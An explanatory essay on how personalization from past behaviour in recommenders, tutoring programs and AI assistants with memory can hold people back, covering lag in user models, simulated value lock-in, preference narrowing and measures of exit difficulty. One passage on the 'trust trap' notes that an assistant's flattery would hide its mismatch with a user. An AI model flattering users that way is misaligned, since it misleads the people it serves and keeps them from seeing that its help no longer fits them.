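# Personalization from past behaviour: how it can hold people back, and when help should be withdrawn

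## How systems learn from a person's history, and why that might hold the person back

Personalization means making a computer system behave differently for different people, using information about each of them. A video site fills one person's front page with cooking and another's with chess. A mathematics program sends one pupil back to fractions and lets another go on to ratios. Most of the information is about what a person did in the past, such as what they clicked, which exercises they got right, or what they asked for last month. Tutoring programs have kept such records since the 1970s. Recommender systems, which pick the posts, films or products a person sees first, depend on them, and AI assistants have started keeping lasting records of their users in the last few years.

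People learn things, tire of things and take new jobs, but a system that works from old records may keep giving them what suited them a year ago. If it does tasks for them, it may also deprive them of the practice that would have taught them to do those tasks themselves. Recommender research, experiments with AI assistants and several decades of work on tutoring all bear on whether these problems occur, and on whether a system could detect that someone had outgrown its help and withdraw it in time.

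*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots that interact with people, distinguishes personalisation from customisation and adaptation. In customisation, the user picks the settings, such as a robot's voice, and they stay the same until the user changes them. In adaptation, the system reacts to its surroundings and needs no record of who is there, as when a robot lowers its voice in a noisy room. Personalisation, as the paper defines it, requires the system to infer things about one individual and keep a lasting representation of that person. Real systems mix all three.

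That representation is usually called a user model. *User Models for Adaptive Hypermedia and Adaptive Educational Systems* (Brusilovsky and Millán, 2007) defines it as the information about an individual that a system needs in order to treat different users differently. A user model can therefore be almost anything that a system has estimated or stored about a person and uses to decide how to treat them, such as a probability, a long list of numbers or a sentence in plain English.

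### The personalization cycle

Brusilovsky (1996), in *Methods and techniques of adaptive hypermedia*, drew personalization as a loop in which the system collects data about the user, turns the data into a user model, and uses the model to change what the user gets. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe the same loop for recommenders in three stages called collection, learning and serving. They add that serving affects what users do afterwards. After the first round, the system is therefore collecting data on a person who is responding to choices it has already made for them.

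The social network X (2026) has published the code behind its "For You" feed, which makes a good example of a recommender. When someone opens the feed, the system fetches their recent history of likes, replies and shares, along with the list of accounts they follow. It gathers candidate posts, some from those accounts and some from the whole network by similarity to the user's history. A neural network then estimates, for each candidate, the probabilities of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, muting the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

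score = Σ weight(action) × P(action)

X's system gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. It removes posts the person has already seen, lowers the scores of repeated authors, and shows the posts with the highest scores. Whatever the person does with those posts is added to the history used next time. X has removed all hand-made features from the system, so its description of the person comes mostly from this engagement history. That description is a set of numbers, without readable entries such as "likes chess".

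*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general process with a function R(u, i, t), which estimates how relevant item i is to user u at time t. The recommender displays the k items with the highest values, and after people have chosen, the system retrains and the values change. The model also lets people choose items on their own from outside the displayed list, so a person might get away from an old record without relying on the recommender.

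Tutoring programs run the cycle in two loops, according to VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems*. The outer loop runs once per problem, and the inner loop runs once per step of the student's solution. The inner loop can give feedback and hints on the step and update the estimate of what the student can do. The outer loop then uses that estimate to pick the next problem. Cognitive Tutors, a well-known family of these programs, keep choosing problems this way until the student has mastered every skill the unit targets, according to *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026). In the tutors described in Mitrovic's *Large-Scale Deployment of three intelligent web-based database tutors* (2006), one component diagnoses each submitted solution and updates the student model (the tutoring field's name for a user model), and another uses the diagnosis to produce feedback.

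An AI assistant with memory follows the same cycle but records what it learns in ordinary language. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, mostly saved a note when a user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the system that followed, in which a background process goes through many past conversations and builds a picture of the user, including things the user mentioned only in passing. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the sources as past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. The assistant uses whatever part of this seems relevant to answer a new question, and the next update draws on the resulting conversation. Users can read a summary of the memory and correct it because it is written in words rather than stored as a list of numbers.

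The three kinds of system collect different evidence. A tutor records attempts, including failed ones. A recommender records choices among the items it displayed. An assistant mostly records requests, and a request for a piece of work is weak evidence of whether the person could have done it.

### What a user model may hold

Suppose an analyst needs figures from her company's database but can't write the query to get them. A query is a short program, usually in a language called SQL, that states which records to fetch and how to combine them. For a year she describes what she wants to an AI assistant and pastes the finished query into the database. The assistant's memory comes to include a note that she wants finished queries without explanation. Then she decides she wants to learn to write them herself.

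The line in the memory was accurate throughout that year, but it is much less clear what kind of fact it recorded. She may prefer short answers, or she may have lacked the skill to use longer ones. She may once have typed "just give me the query" and meant it as a standing instruction, or her only goal may have been to finish a report due every Friday. Her requests would have looked the same in each case, but preferences, skills, instructions and goals go out of date in different ways.

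User models in recommenders mainly record interests, which can drift in any direction without any one direction counting as progress. Those in tutors mainly record skill, often in an overlay model, which lists the concepts in a subject with a value for each, such as the probability that the student knows it. Gaining skill does count as progress, but Brusilovsky and Millán point out that knowledge grows with learning and shrinks with forgetting, sometimes within one session, so a system that relies on it has to keep revising its estimate. Development here means lasting change in skills or goals where one direction counts as progress, as opposed to a passing mood or random variation in what someone clicks.

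A standing instruction, like a setting, holds until somebody changes it. It can easily outlast the reason for it, because the person who gave it may have forgotten doing so. ChatGPT's custom instructions are of this type, and OpenAI distinguishes this direct guidance from the memory that develops across conversations. If the analyst has stated her preference for finished queries in her custom instructions, a designer might reasonably hesitate to let an inference override it.

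Brusilovsky and Millán call the goal the most changeable feature of a user, since it almost always differs from one session to the next. Brusilovsky's earlier review distinguishes low-level goals, such as solving the problem on the screen, from high-level ones, such as learning a subject, which last longer. The analyst still needs Friday's figures, a low-level goal, but now she also wants to learn SQL, a high-level one. The quickest way to get the figures does little to help her learn SQL. Her goals therefore don't fit systems that work from a fixed catalogue of goals, which typically assume that a user has exactly one goal at a time, or one at each level of a hierarchy where the lower goals serve the higher.

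### Assisted performance, unassisted performance and offloading

The analyst may write twenty correct queries in a morning with the assistant open, and none on a day when the service is down. Her assisted performance is how well she does the task when help is available, and her unassisted performance, the usual measure of skill, is how well she does it without help. Assisted performance depends on both the person and the helper, so it can rise all year because the company behind the assistant has released better models, while the analyst's own ability stays the same.

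The analyst has been offloading, which means handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. People do this constantly and mostly with good reason; few would be better off doing long division by hand. They can also offload more or less of a task. Producing a query involves deciding what question the figures should answer, finding the tables that hold the data, writing the code and checking the result. The analyst might hand over only the code and stay practised at the rest, or hand over everything except the copying and pasting.

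Whether low unassisted performance is a problem depends on what she needs. It matters when the tool is unavailable, or if she wants the skill for its own sake or for her next job. It also matters when someone has to judge the tool's work, because a query can run without an error message and still count every customer twice. If none of these applies, she may have lost nothing she cared about over a year of finished queries.

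### The worry in six premises

Stated as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. The system treats the person as fixed. The assistant goes on handling the analyst as someone who wants finished queries.
2. Acting on an old estimate affects the person. What the assistant gives her changes what she does next, and perhaps what she becomes able to do.
3. Help can displace the practice that builds skill. Each finished query is one she did not try to write.
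4. Less help, at the right time, would leave her more able.
5. A system can tell when that time has come.
6. It may act on that judgement.

Any of these premises could be false, and the consequences depend on which one is. The first three describe a harm and the last three a remedy. If only the fifth is false, the harm remains, but someone other than the system has to decide when to cut back the help. If the third is false, the other premises matter little in the analyst's case.

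The first premise, in its technical form, is the assumption of a stationary user, one whose tastes, skills and goals do not change over time. It is easy to overstate, since hardly any designer would defend it as a description of people, and the cycle exists to revise estimates. But revision can come too slowly, or catch some kinds of change and miss others. OpenAI illustrates its updated memory with a trip. Once July is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went. The date is enough to trigger that update, but there is no date after which "wants finished queries" expires. The analyst can still tell the assistant that she wants to learn, and if it then responds to what she has just asked for, the old line in its memory does her no harm.

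The second premise is needed because an outdated estimate is also harmless if nobody acts on it. In *The Personalization Paradox*, Ontañón and Zhu (2021) argue that acting on a user model changes the person's surroundings, and so changes the behaviour the model is supposed to capture. They imagine a film service that wrongly concludes that a viewer likes only science fiction. It offers her nothing else, so her choices seem to confirm the mistake. They also describe a case where the model is right at first but the person then changes, partly in response to the system. Programs designed to change people are especially prone to this problem, since their user models may "reflect the user at the start, rather than what she has become". For example, a tutor that succeeds makes its own earlier estimate of the student wrong. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily people can bypass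 what the system offers them.

The third premise does not depend on personalization. An assistant with no memory that gave everybody finished queries would replace just as much practice. Memory could, however, lead an assistant to keep giving the analyst finished queries after her goal has changed. The premise would be false for her if she learned SQL from reading the queries she pasted, or practised somewhere else.

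Even if help displaces practice, withdrawing it might not restore the practice. She might get stuck, miss Friday's deadline and give up, without the figures or the skill. That is why the fourth premise includes the words "at the right time". Educational researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. One traditional response is fading, which means gradually reducing support.

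For the fifth premise there is a limit that can be stated exactly. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, write S for the user's present state, H for everything the system has observed so far and A for the action it takes. Since the system learns about this particular user only through H,

I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The system's actions cannot track the person more closely than its observations do. A more capable AI model can make better use of the same history, but it cannot add facts about the user that the history lacks. The analyst's log would look much the same whether or not she had quietly learned to write a simple query, so as evidence of her skill it is close to worthless, however clever the program that reads it. One query that she wrote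 by herself would help more than another hundred requests.

The sixth premise is about the authority to withhold help. A school that assigns a tutoring program has already decided that its pupils should learn the material, so the program can hold back answers. The analyst's assistant has no such mandate. The analyst is an adult with a deadline, and she may want to learn on some days and not on others. Her feedback will not settle whether the assistant should hold back, because the system receives only her immediate evaluation of an action at the time. Talebirad and colleagues distinguish this from her later, considered view of whether the action did her any good. For example, she may rate a finished query highly when she receives it and wish months later that she had written it herself.

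## From an outdated estimate to lock-in

A system treats a person as fixed when it assumes that the process producing her behaviour stays the same, even though the behaviour itself varies from day to day. Suppose a viewer has a 70% chance of picking a comedy each evening and a 30% chance of picking a documentary. She will sometimes watch three documentaries in a row, but she is a stationary user as long as those probabilities don't change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version for recommenders. It represents a person's tastes as a list of numbers, and her rating of an item as the match between the item and those tastes, plus random noise. Her tastes change from one recommendation to the next by some function of her history. For a static user that function is always zero, so only the noise varies.

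People's tastes may change at random. A listener might want a little more jazz one month and a little less the next, with no tendency either way. Some recommenders model taste this way, as a random walk, and assume that their recommendations don't affect it. The best forecast of a random walk is its present position, and it moves away from its starting point slowly. After 100 equal steps, it is typically about 10 steps from where it began, whereas a taste that always moves in the same direction is 100 steps away. Over two or three steps, random and steady change are hard to tell apart.

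Other changes reverse on a regular schedule. Someone who bakes every December and stops in January has not made a lasting change, and a system that takes a month to detect her baking will start recommending cake tins in January, when she no longer wants them.

People's tastes tend to change in a similar direction as they gain experience. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, studied this in 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. On the site RateBeer, the highest-rated beers are mostly very hoppy, but beginners rate almost all lagers higher than experts do, while experts rate almost all strong ales higher, with differences of up to half a star. The researchers assigned each reviewer an experience level that could rise or stay the same but never fall, and trained a separate recommender for each level. Reviewers moved up at their own pace, on a "personal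 clock", so two people could have similar tastes at the same level even if they reached it years apart. This method predicted ratings better than a standard recommender, and the improvement was much larger than with a model in which the whole community changed together.

McAuley and Leskovec assumed that experience never falls, so their method could not have shown anyone losing it. They also do not claim that experienced reviewers have better taste. But their results fit a common path that many people follow at their own pace, which a random walk would not produce.

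### How far an average trails behind

The simplest way to keep an estimate current is an exponential moving average:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

V(t) is the person's current position on some scale, M(t) is what the user model has recorded, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest observation. Commercial systems are more complicated, but most of the difficulty already arises in this simple version.

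Suppose the analyst is gradually coming to want explanations with her queries. Put her wish for explanation on a scale from 0 to 100 and let it rise by v points a week. Each week she adds v to the gap between herself and the model, and the update removes a fraction λ of the gap that was there before:

gap(t+1) = (1 − λ) gap(t) + v

The gap stops growing at v/λ, where these two amounts are equal. If she moves one point a week and λ is 0.1, the model ends up 10 points behind, so its estimate matches where she was ten weeks earlier. With λ at 0.5, it ends up two points behind. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, gets the same figures from the average age of the observations in such an estimate, which is 1/λ periods. The estimate trails a trend or a turning point by that many periods.

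A larger λ also makes the estimate noisier. Suppose that in one hectic week she wants only finished queries, and her score drops 40 points below its usual level. The estimate falls by 4 points with λ at 0.1 and by 20 with λ at 0.5. In general, if the noise in the observations has variance σ², the resulting noise in the estimate has variance λσ²/(2 − λ). Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag to a fifth but makes the standard deviation of this noise about two and a half times as large. Jensen (2004), in *Forecasting Theory*, concludes that practical forecasting needs a value in between.

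Nau tested several values of λ on a series of 99 observations whose local average slowly rises and falls. Predicting the overall mean gave a typical error of 121, and predicting that each observation would equal the last one gave 122, so weighting all the observations equally did about as badly as using only the latest. The best setting, λ = 0.3, reduced the error to 98, and anything between 0.2 and 0.5 was nearly as good.

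The moving average lags behind a steady trend because it has no term for one. Nau describes a version that estimates both the current level and the rate of change, then adds the expected change to each forecast. In principle, this removes the lag behind someone who develops at a constant speed. But when Nau let his software choose the settings, it allowed the trend estimate to change only very slowly, averaging over roughly 125 periods. The software was minimising errors one step ahead, and a trend makes little difference over one step. A recommender tuned to predict the next click could miss slow development for the same reason.

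AI assistants also have the problem that their evidence arrives irregularly. *STALE* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents can recognise outdated memories, describes conversations as sparse, partial observations of a user's changing state. If an assistant updates its estimate once per conversation, a lag of ten updates is ten days for someone who uses it daily and ten months for someone who uses it monthly.

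An outdated estimate does not always lead to a wrong action. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes a person's true preferences from the estimate an agent has stored, and counts an error only when the agent's action differs from the best one under the true preferences. Suppose the analyst's assistant adds an explanation whenever its estimate of her wish for one is above 50. If the estimate lags by ten points, her answers will lack explanations she wants for about ten weeks, while her actual wish rises from 50 to 60. Before and after that, the estimate is just as outdated, but she gets the right kind of answer.

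### Adding influence

So far, the analyst has changed at her own pace, whatever the user model contained. Similarly, a bathroom scale that displays a monthly average lags behind a diet without slowing it. Lock-in occurs when a system slows or prevents a person's own change by acting on an outdated user model, so the system must influence the person as well as lag behind them.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, combine the two in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a list of 60 numbers, V. The assistant's estimate of those values, M, follows the moving average above. A third list, E, represents the surroundings as the values that would serve the person best under present conditions. E shifts as society changes, either gradually or in sudden shocks.

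At every step four things change a person's values. There is a little random exploration, a pull towards the average of her neighbours in a social network, learning from the surroundings, and the influence of the assistant. The last two are:

learning: w (E − V)

influence: α (M − V)

Learning moves the person a fraction w of the way towards E. The assistant moves her a fraction α of the way towards its own record of her past. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α could also be seen as a type of AI influence. "Influence" describes its role in the equations more clearly.

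The long-run behaviour is easiest to follow for one person and one assistant, without exploration or neighbours, in surroundings that move at a constant speed v:

dV/dt = α (M − V) + w (E − V)

dM/dt = λ (V − M)

After a while all three move at speed v. The assistant's record can do so only if it trails the person by v/λ, the same lag as before. From that distance it pulls her back with a strength of αv/λ. To keep moving at v against this pull she needs a stronger push from her surroundings, and since that push is proportional to her distance from them, she must be further away:

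distance from person to surroundings = (1 + α/λ) × v/w

The assistant's record is further back still, by another v/λ. The default values in the simulations are α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. These are the resulting distances, with w at 0.05 throughout:

| Setting | Person behind surroundings | User model behind person | User model behind surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence (α = 0, λ = 0.1) | 20v | 10v | 30v |
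| Default values (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 40v | 10v | 50v |
| Faster updating (α = 0.1, λ = 0.5) | 24v | 2v | 26v |
| Stronger influence (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 120v | 10v | 130v |

Someone with no assistant would trail her surroundings by 20v, because learning takes time, and the default assistant doubles that lag. But the distance between the person and the user model is 10v whether the assistant's influence is zero, moderate or strong. A company that measured only how well its user models matched its users would therefore get the same result for people it was holding back badly and people it was not affecting.

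The users might not notice either. In the simulations, how likely people are to use the assistant depends only on how closely its record matches their current values, so a person who has fallen behind along with her assistant still finds that it suits her. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and add that flattery from an assistant would make it harder to escape by hiding any remaining mismatch.

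Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the total error of the pair. This is a weighted average of the squared distances of the person and the user model from the surroundings, where the weight is the probability that the person uses the assistant:

total error = (v²/(λw)²) × [(1 − P)(α + λ)² + P(α + λ + w)²]

P is that probability. It doesn't change with α, because the gap between the person and the model doesn't. Both squared terms grow with α, so the total error rises with every increase in influence, and any constant level of influence above zero produces more error than none.

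This follows almost directly from how the model represents influence. The assistant pulls the person towards a record that always lags behind her, and the surroundings always define success, so a stronger pull can only hurt. The simulated assistant also carries out delegated tasks equally faithfully at every value of α, so reducing α has no downside in the model. A real assistant that used less of what it knew about someone would probably also be less useful to her, and the theorem does not account for that loss.

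The theorem also does not establish that the harm is large. The default speed of change in the simulations is 0.002 per step. If the surroundings moved steadily at that speed, the default assistant would double the person's distance from them, from 0.04 to 0.08. The paper measures how well a person's own values serve her as exp(−2 × distance²), which would fall from about 0.997 to 0.987. Lock-in is much more serious in this model when influence is strong, updating is slow or the world changes abruptly.

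The same equations give the speed of recovery after a sudden shock. Without the assistant's influence, the slowest part of the remaining distance shrinks by about 63% every 20 steps. The same reduction takes 46 steps with the default assistant and 128 when α is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues find the same pattern in their simulated population, where recovery times rise sharply once α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1.

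But recovery never stops completely. The researchers prove that the system settles down after any disturbance. If the surroundings then stay still, the assistant's record catches up with the person, the pull vanishes and she ends up where she would have been anyway. In their starkest simulation, a strongly influenced population seems to get trapped after an extreme shock, but the simulation ran for only 120 steps after the shock. If recovery covers 63% of the distance in 128 steps, much of the distance would still remain at that point. The paper's "value lock-in" is therefore a long delay, which lasts indefinitely only if the surroundings keep moving.

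The delay grows if people also depend on the assistant to learn about their surroundings. In one extension of the model, a fraction φ of the person's view of her surroundings comes from the assistant's record instead of the surroundings themselves. This both adds to the pull and weakens learning. With φ at one half and the other values at their defaults, she would trail by 90v instead of 40v.

Faster updating removes most of the damage in the table, but the simulated assistant observes a person's values exactly, so a high λ has no downside there. With noisy evidence, the assistant would adjust to passing moods and one-off requests, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that rapid adjustment could cause oscillation. They also propose letting α fall whenever a person is far from what her surroundings require. λ has to rise as well, because a slowly updated record stays near her old values and the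 assistant would pull her back toward them once α recovers. Both changes depend on measuring how far she is from what her surroundings require, and a real assistant would have only indirect signals of this.

### What the equations take for granted

The model's most important assumption is that influence pulls people towards a stored version of themselves. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted participants' views on policy, and short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. These experiments are good evidence that AI can change people's minds, but the direction of the change came from the opinions built into the language model or the aim of the dialogue. They don't show that an assistant working from an old record of someone pulls that person back towards it.

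Some psychological evidence supports such a pull. Curmei and colleagues review the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. In one experiment, each exposure raised the attractiveness of a product's shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when it drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. They model the effect as a person's preferences moving part of the way towards whatever the person has just seen. If a system shows people items that match its old record of them, the equation for this movement becomes the same as Tomašev and colleagues' influence term.

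But Curmei and colleagues also describe effects that work differently. In hedonic adaptation, pleasure returns to a baseline over time. Students who stuck a sticker of their choice on an everyday object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later, on a 100-point scale, and in another study people's enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three short viewings. In operant conditioning, people are drawn to things that turn out better than they expected and put off by things that turn out worse. Someone whose taste has changed might find the old recommendations disappointing, which would push her further from her old taste. Depending on which effect is strongest, an outdated user model could hold people back, make no lasting difference or speed up the change in their tastes.

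Some of the persistence may come from people themselves. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2024) models a person whose preferences depend on her memory of her own past choices, with older choices counting for less. If a choice's weight is multiplied by γ each round, her memory covers about the last 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or ten rounds when γ is 0.9. She can be slow to change even when nobody has a user model of her. The recommender affects her only by deciding which few items she can choose from. Agarwal and Brown prove that a well-chosen sequence of menus can still steer her towards almost any mix of choices over time, provided that her preferences generally rise with familiarity and her memory is short compared with the whole period. So in their model, habit alone does not lock anyone in, and much depends on which menus she is shown.

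Another assumption is that the surroundings define what is good, so falling behind them always counts as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that this fails when norms change for the worse, for instance when a society abandons protections for human rights, and that an attachment to earlier values could then protect people. On a smaller scale, if everyone in the analyst's office stops checking figures because the software is usually right, an assistant that keeps her in the habit of checking them helps her. The paper draws on the philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew for the idea that a person's future values deserve weight, but in the equations the surroundings have to stand in for those values.

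The model is also about values, and applying it to skills is only an analogy. A stored estimate of the analyst's SQL skill doesn't pull her skill towards it, but she may lose practice. In the notation above, lost practice is naturally represented by a smaller w, the rate at which she learns. Halving w from 0.05 to 0.025, with no pull at all, would leave her 40v behind, exactly as far as the default assistant does. But λ no longer appears in the calculation, so even if the assistant had a perfect, current estimate of what she can do, she would be just as far behind if it kept writing her queries. Faster updating can relieve the kind of lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe, but it doesn't address missing practice unless the system also changes how much it helps.

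### Narrowing without any lag

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show that personalization could limit people even if it never fell behind them. They assume that people move towards content they see and like, and away from content they see and dislike. A person's tastes are an arrow p of length 1 and an item is another such arrow, q. Her liking for the item is p·q, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After she sees it, her tastes become

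p + η (p·q) q

rescaled to length 1, where η measures how impressionable she is.

Each time she sees the item, the part of p that points along q grows by a factor of 1 + η, and the part at right angles to q stays the same. After rescaling, p has turned towards q, and the tangent of the angle between them has shrunk by a factor of 1 + η. If η is 0.1 and a recommender keeps showing the same item to someone with a moderate liking of 0.5 for it, her liking rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. If she had disliked it slightly at the start, she would have come to dislike it completely.

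High ratings are therefore easy to achieve in this model. A recommender can pick any item a person mildly likes, show it forever, and lose only a fixed total amount of satisfaction compared with perfect recommendations. A platform could not tell from the ratings whether it had found out what she liked or had made her like what it offered. If it shows everyone the available item closest to their tastes, people who are shown the same item end up with identical tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse and distinguish it from polarization, in which a whole population splits between two poles. The narrowing occurs because the catalogue has less variety than people's tastes, not because an estimate is outdated.

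They then ask how a recommender could avoid changing a person's tastes. Always showing the item nearest to her original tastes fails, because her tastes drift towards that item. Choosing at random among several items can work. For example, if her tastes lie exactly midway between two items, each less than 45 degrees away, the recommender can show each item half the time. The sideways pulls then cancel on average, and her tastes stay near where they were. With more items, the recommender has to choose probabilities so that the mixture reinforces her original tastes more strongly than any other direction. The paper gives a method for calculating these probabilities.

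This works only if the catalogue contains suitable items on different sides of her tastes, and if the recommender is given those tastes or can infer them from reactions that its own recommendations are already changing. She must also become less impressionable over time. If η stays constant, each new item keeps shifting her tastes and they never settle.

The collapse may not be so complete. Curmei and colleagues consider a model implausible if people in it end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, and they note that audits of real platforms have not found effects as strong as theoretical models imply. Dean and Morgenstern themselves mention boredom, which works in the opposite direction, but their equations leave it out.

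Dean and Morgenstern's remedy raises a different problem for development. It scores a recommender by how close people stay to their original tastes, with a perfect score for no change at all. They intend this as protection against manipulation, and it is sensible within their model, where only recommendations change people. Actual people also change for reasons of their own. A RateBeer newcomer who was starting to appreciate bitter ales would count as a failure, and a recommender that followed this goal would choose beers to bring her back to lager. The stationary user, originally a simplifying assumption, would become an outcome the system works to produce. It would be fairer to compare her tastes with how they would have developed without the recommender, but nobody can observe that directly.

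### Where it is right to assume stability

A user model should sometimes be slow to change. For example, a food-delivery service might record a customer's peanut allergy as a probability of 1 and update it after each order using a moving average with λ at 0.1. If she buys peanut noodles for a housemate seven times, the estimate falls to 0.48, which means she is now rated more likely than not to be free of the allergy. This kind of updating is appropriate for a taste. With an allergy, missing a real recovery would deprive her of a few dishes, while inferring a false one could put her in hospital, so only an explicit statement from her should change the entry.

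Most people have both stable and changing preferences. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that serve the same user over a long period, follows one woman through 20 tasks. She stops liking spicy food and pork and starts to like Cantonese dishes and durian, but throughout she wants restaurants rated at least 4.3 and delivery within 30 minutes. One memory system kept a running summary, removing her old tastes and keeping the two fixed requirements even when they were irrelevant to the current task. Another searched its stored notes for passages relevant to each request. The summary system received 0.18 more reward over the 20 tasks, mainly because the search system failed to retrieve things it had stored. Using a single λ for all her preferences would have served her badly, because any value that allowed quick enough updates to follow her changing tastes in food could also have erased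 requirements she still had.

One alternative is to require different amounts of evidence for different kinds of entry. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) do this in *PersonaMem-v3* when they build test users from social media records. An explicit signal, such as a like, counts for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, counts for half a point. They accept a lasting preference after 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. A short-term interest, such as in a trip or purchase, needs only three points because it has less time to accumulate support and may expire afterwards. However, the records cover just 30 days, so a preference accepted as lasting has been observed for a month at most, and enthusiasm for a new hobby could easily last that long.

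Accessibility settings show that the type of entry doesn't determine whether help should be withdrawn either. A blind person needs image descriptions every day, and withholding them now and then to check whether she still does would only get in her way. Someone recovering from an eye operation may need the same descriptions for only a few weeks. Their requests could look identical in a log, so asking them is probably the quickest way to find out whose need is temporary.

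## Recommenders: is it hard to outgrow a recorded taste?

A recommender may keep offering thrillers to someone who has lost interest in them because it is slow to detect the change. If those offers also keep her reading thrillers, she is locked in. But she could be giving them up gradually, and would have taken just as long using only a public library. Her ratings might look the same in all three cases, so lock-in is hard to measure in real people.

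### Measuring how hard it is to leave

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) proposed a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, intended as a rough guide to how much effort a person must make before a recommender detects that her preferences have changed.

The measure uses only ratings. For each category, such as thrillers, and each period of time, it adds up a person's ratings, weighting each one by how well the item fits the category:

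score = Σ relevance(item) × rating(item)

A five-star thriller adds 5 to a user's thriller score, while a five-star romance with a murder in it might add 2. The upper threshold is two standard deviations above the average of her recent scores, and the lower threshold is two below. If her score rises above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one, she counts as having changed her preference. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores in between.

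Suppose one reader scores 10, 8 and 6 after a burst of thrillers before she drops below the lower threshold, giving her a barrier of 24. Another reader takes twice as long, with scores of 10, 10, 8, 8, 6 and 6, and has a barrier of 48. The calculation does not show why they differ. Rakova and Chowdhury used data from the film site MovieLens, which does not publish the lists it recommended, so their measure includes no recommendations. A reader who had never used a recommender could also have a barrier of 48. They calculated the measure for a single MovieLens user as an illustration, and warned that it does not generalise easily across users.

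Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, applied this measure to Amazon. Because predictable customers may be more profitable, he asked whether Amazon's book recommendations had made it harder for people to change their preferences. He started with about 51 million ratings from some 15 million people between 1998 and 2018, but only 50,626 of those people had rated more than 20 books and completed a change of preference as the measure defines it. After allowing for differences between users, between categories and in the number of ratings, he found that the barrier rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades.

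But the measure scores only completed changes, so it leaves out the people who matter most, such as someone who never managed to leave thrillers. It also leaves out anyone who dropped them at once, with no ratings in between. The people who remain are unusually active reviewers, and their public ratings were probably a small part of what Amazon's recommender learned from, compared with purchases and browsing. There are also few observations from the early years. Rystrøm acknowledges most of these problems and concludes that he has no "smoking gun" for manipulation. Without a comparison group, he also could not separate the effect of the recommender from that of a growing catalogue, which might have given readers more reasons to stay with a category.

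In a 2014 study of MovieLens that Rystrøm reviews, Nguyen and colleagues found that the films people were exposed to became slightly less diverse over time, but less so among people who followed the site's recommendations than among those who ignored them. The study left out people who followed them only sometimes. People who choose to follow recommendations may also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that recommenders don't cause all of the narrowing.

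*Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (Curmei, 2024) measures reachability, the highest probability with which a person could get the system to recommend a particular item, given the actions open to her, such as rating things differently. If no ratings she could give would bring gardening books into her list, the system is limiting her whatever her habits are. Unlike Barrier-to-Exit, reachability does not require anyone to have changed, so it can detect a person who is stuck. But it covers only one round of interaction, and it describes what she could achieve by rating strategically, which few people do.

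### Does the recommender move the taste?

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) models people whose tastes grow stronger when a recommender caters to them. The recommender gives each item a score and converts it into a predicted probability that the person will like the item, with a score of zero meaning 50%. One assumption is that people like items with positive scores more than predicted, and items with negative scores less. For example, the recommender converts a score of 0.5 into a 62% chance, but a moderately impressionable person in the model has a 79% chance of liking the item. The recommender learns from her reaction and raises the score, but her chance of liking the item is then above the new prediction too.

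The researchers prove that even a slight preference grows, so this process would stop only for a person with no preferences at all. In their simulations, people ended up almost certain to like some items and almost certain to dislike the rest. The recommender also found rare content for anyone inclined towards it, even when it was only 0.1% of the catalogue.

In the model from Tomašev and colleagues, an outdated record pulls a person back. Here, her taste is always slightly ahead of the record, moving in the direction the record already shows. The remedies therefore conflict. Faster updating relieved most of the lock-in in the earlier model, whereas Kalimeris and colleagues found that slower updating reduced the narrowing. A designer would need to know which process is occurring before choosing how fast to update the record. The proof also assumes that liking something always strengthens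 the taste for it, so it would not cover people who get bored.

The paper ends with an experiment on Facebook's video recommender. The researchers studied people whose viewing over a week was more than 25% videos with borderline nudity, which did not break the site's rules. For 37,000 of them, the system multiplied the scores of these videos by 0.1, and another 37,000 were the control group. Over three weeks, the treated group saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

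This large experiment on real people tested a remedy for amplification but did not establish that amplification had occurred. Lowering a video's score reduces how often people see it, whether or not their tastes have changed. The extra interactions suggest that some people had been getting more of this content than they wanted, but that could equally have happened because the recommender misjudged a stable taste.

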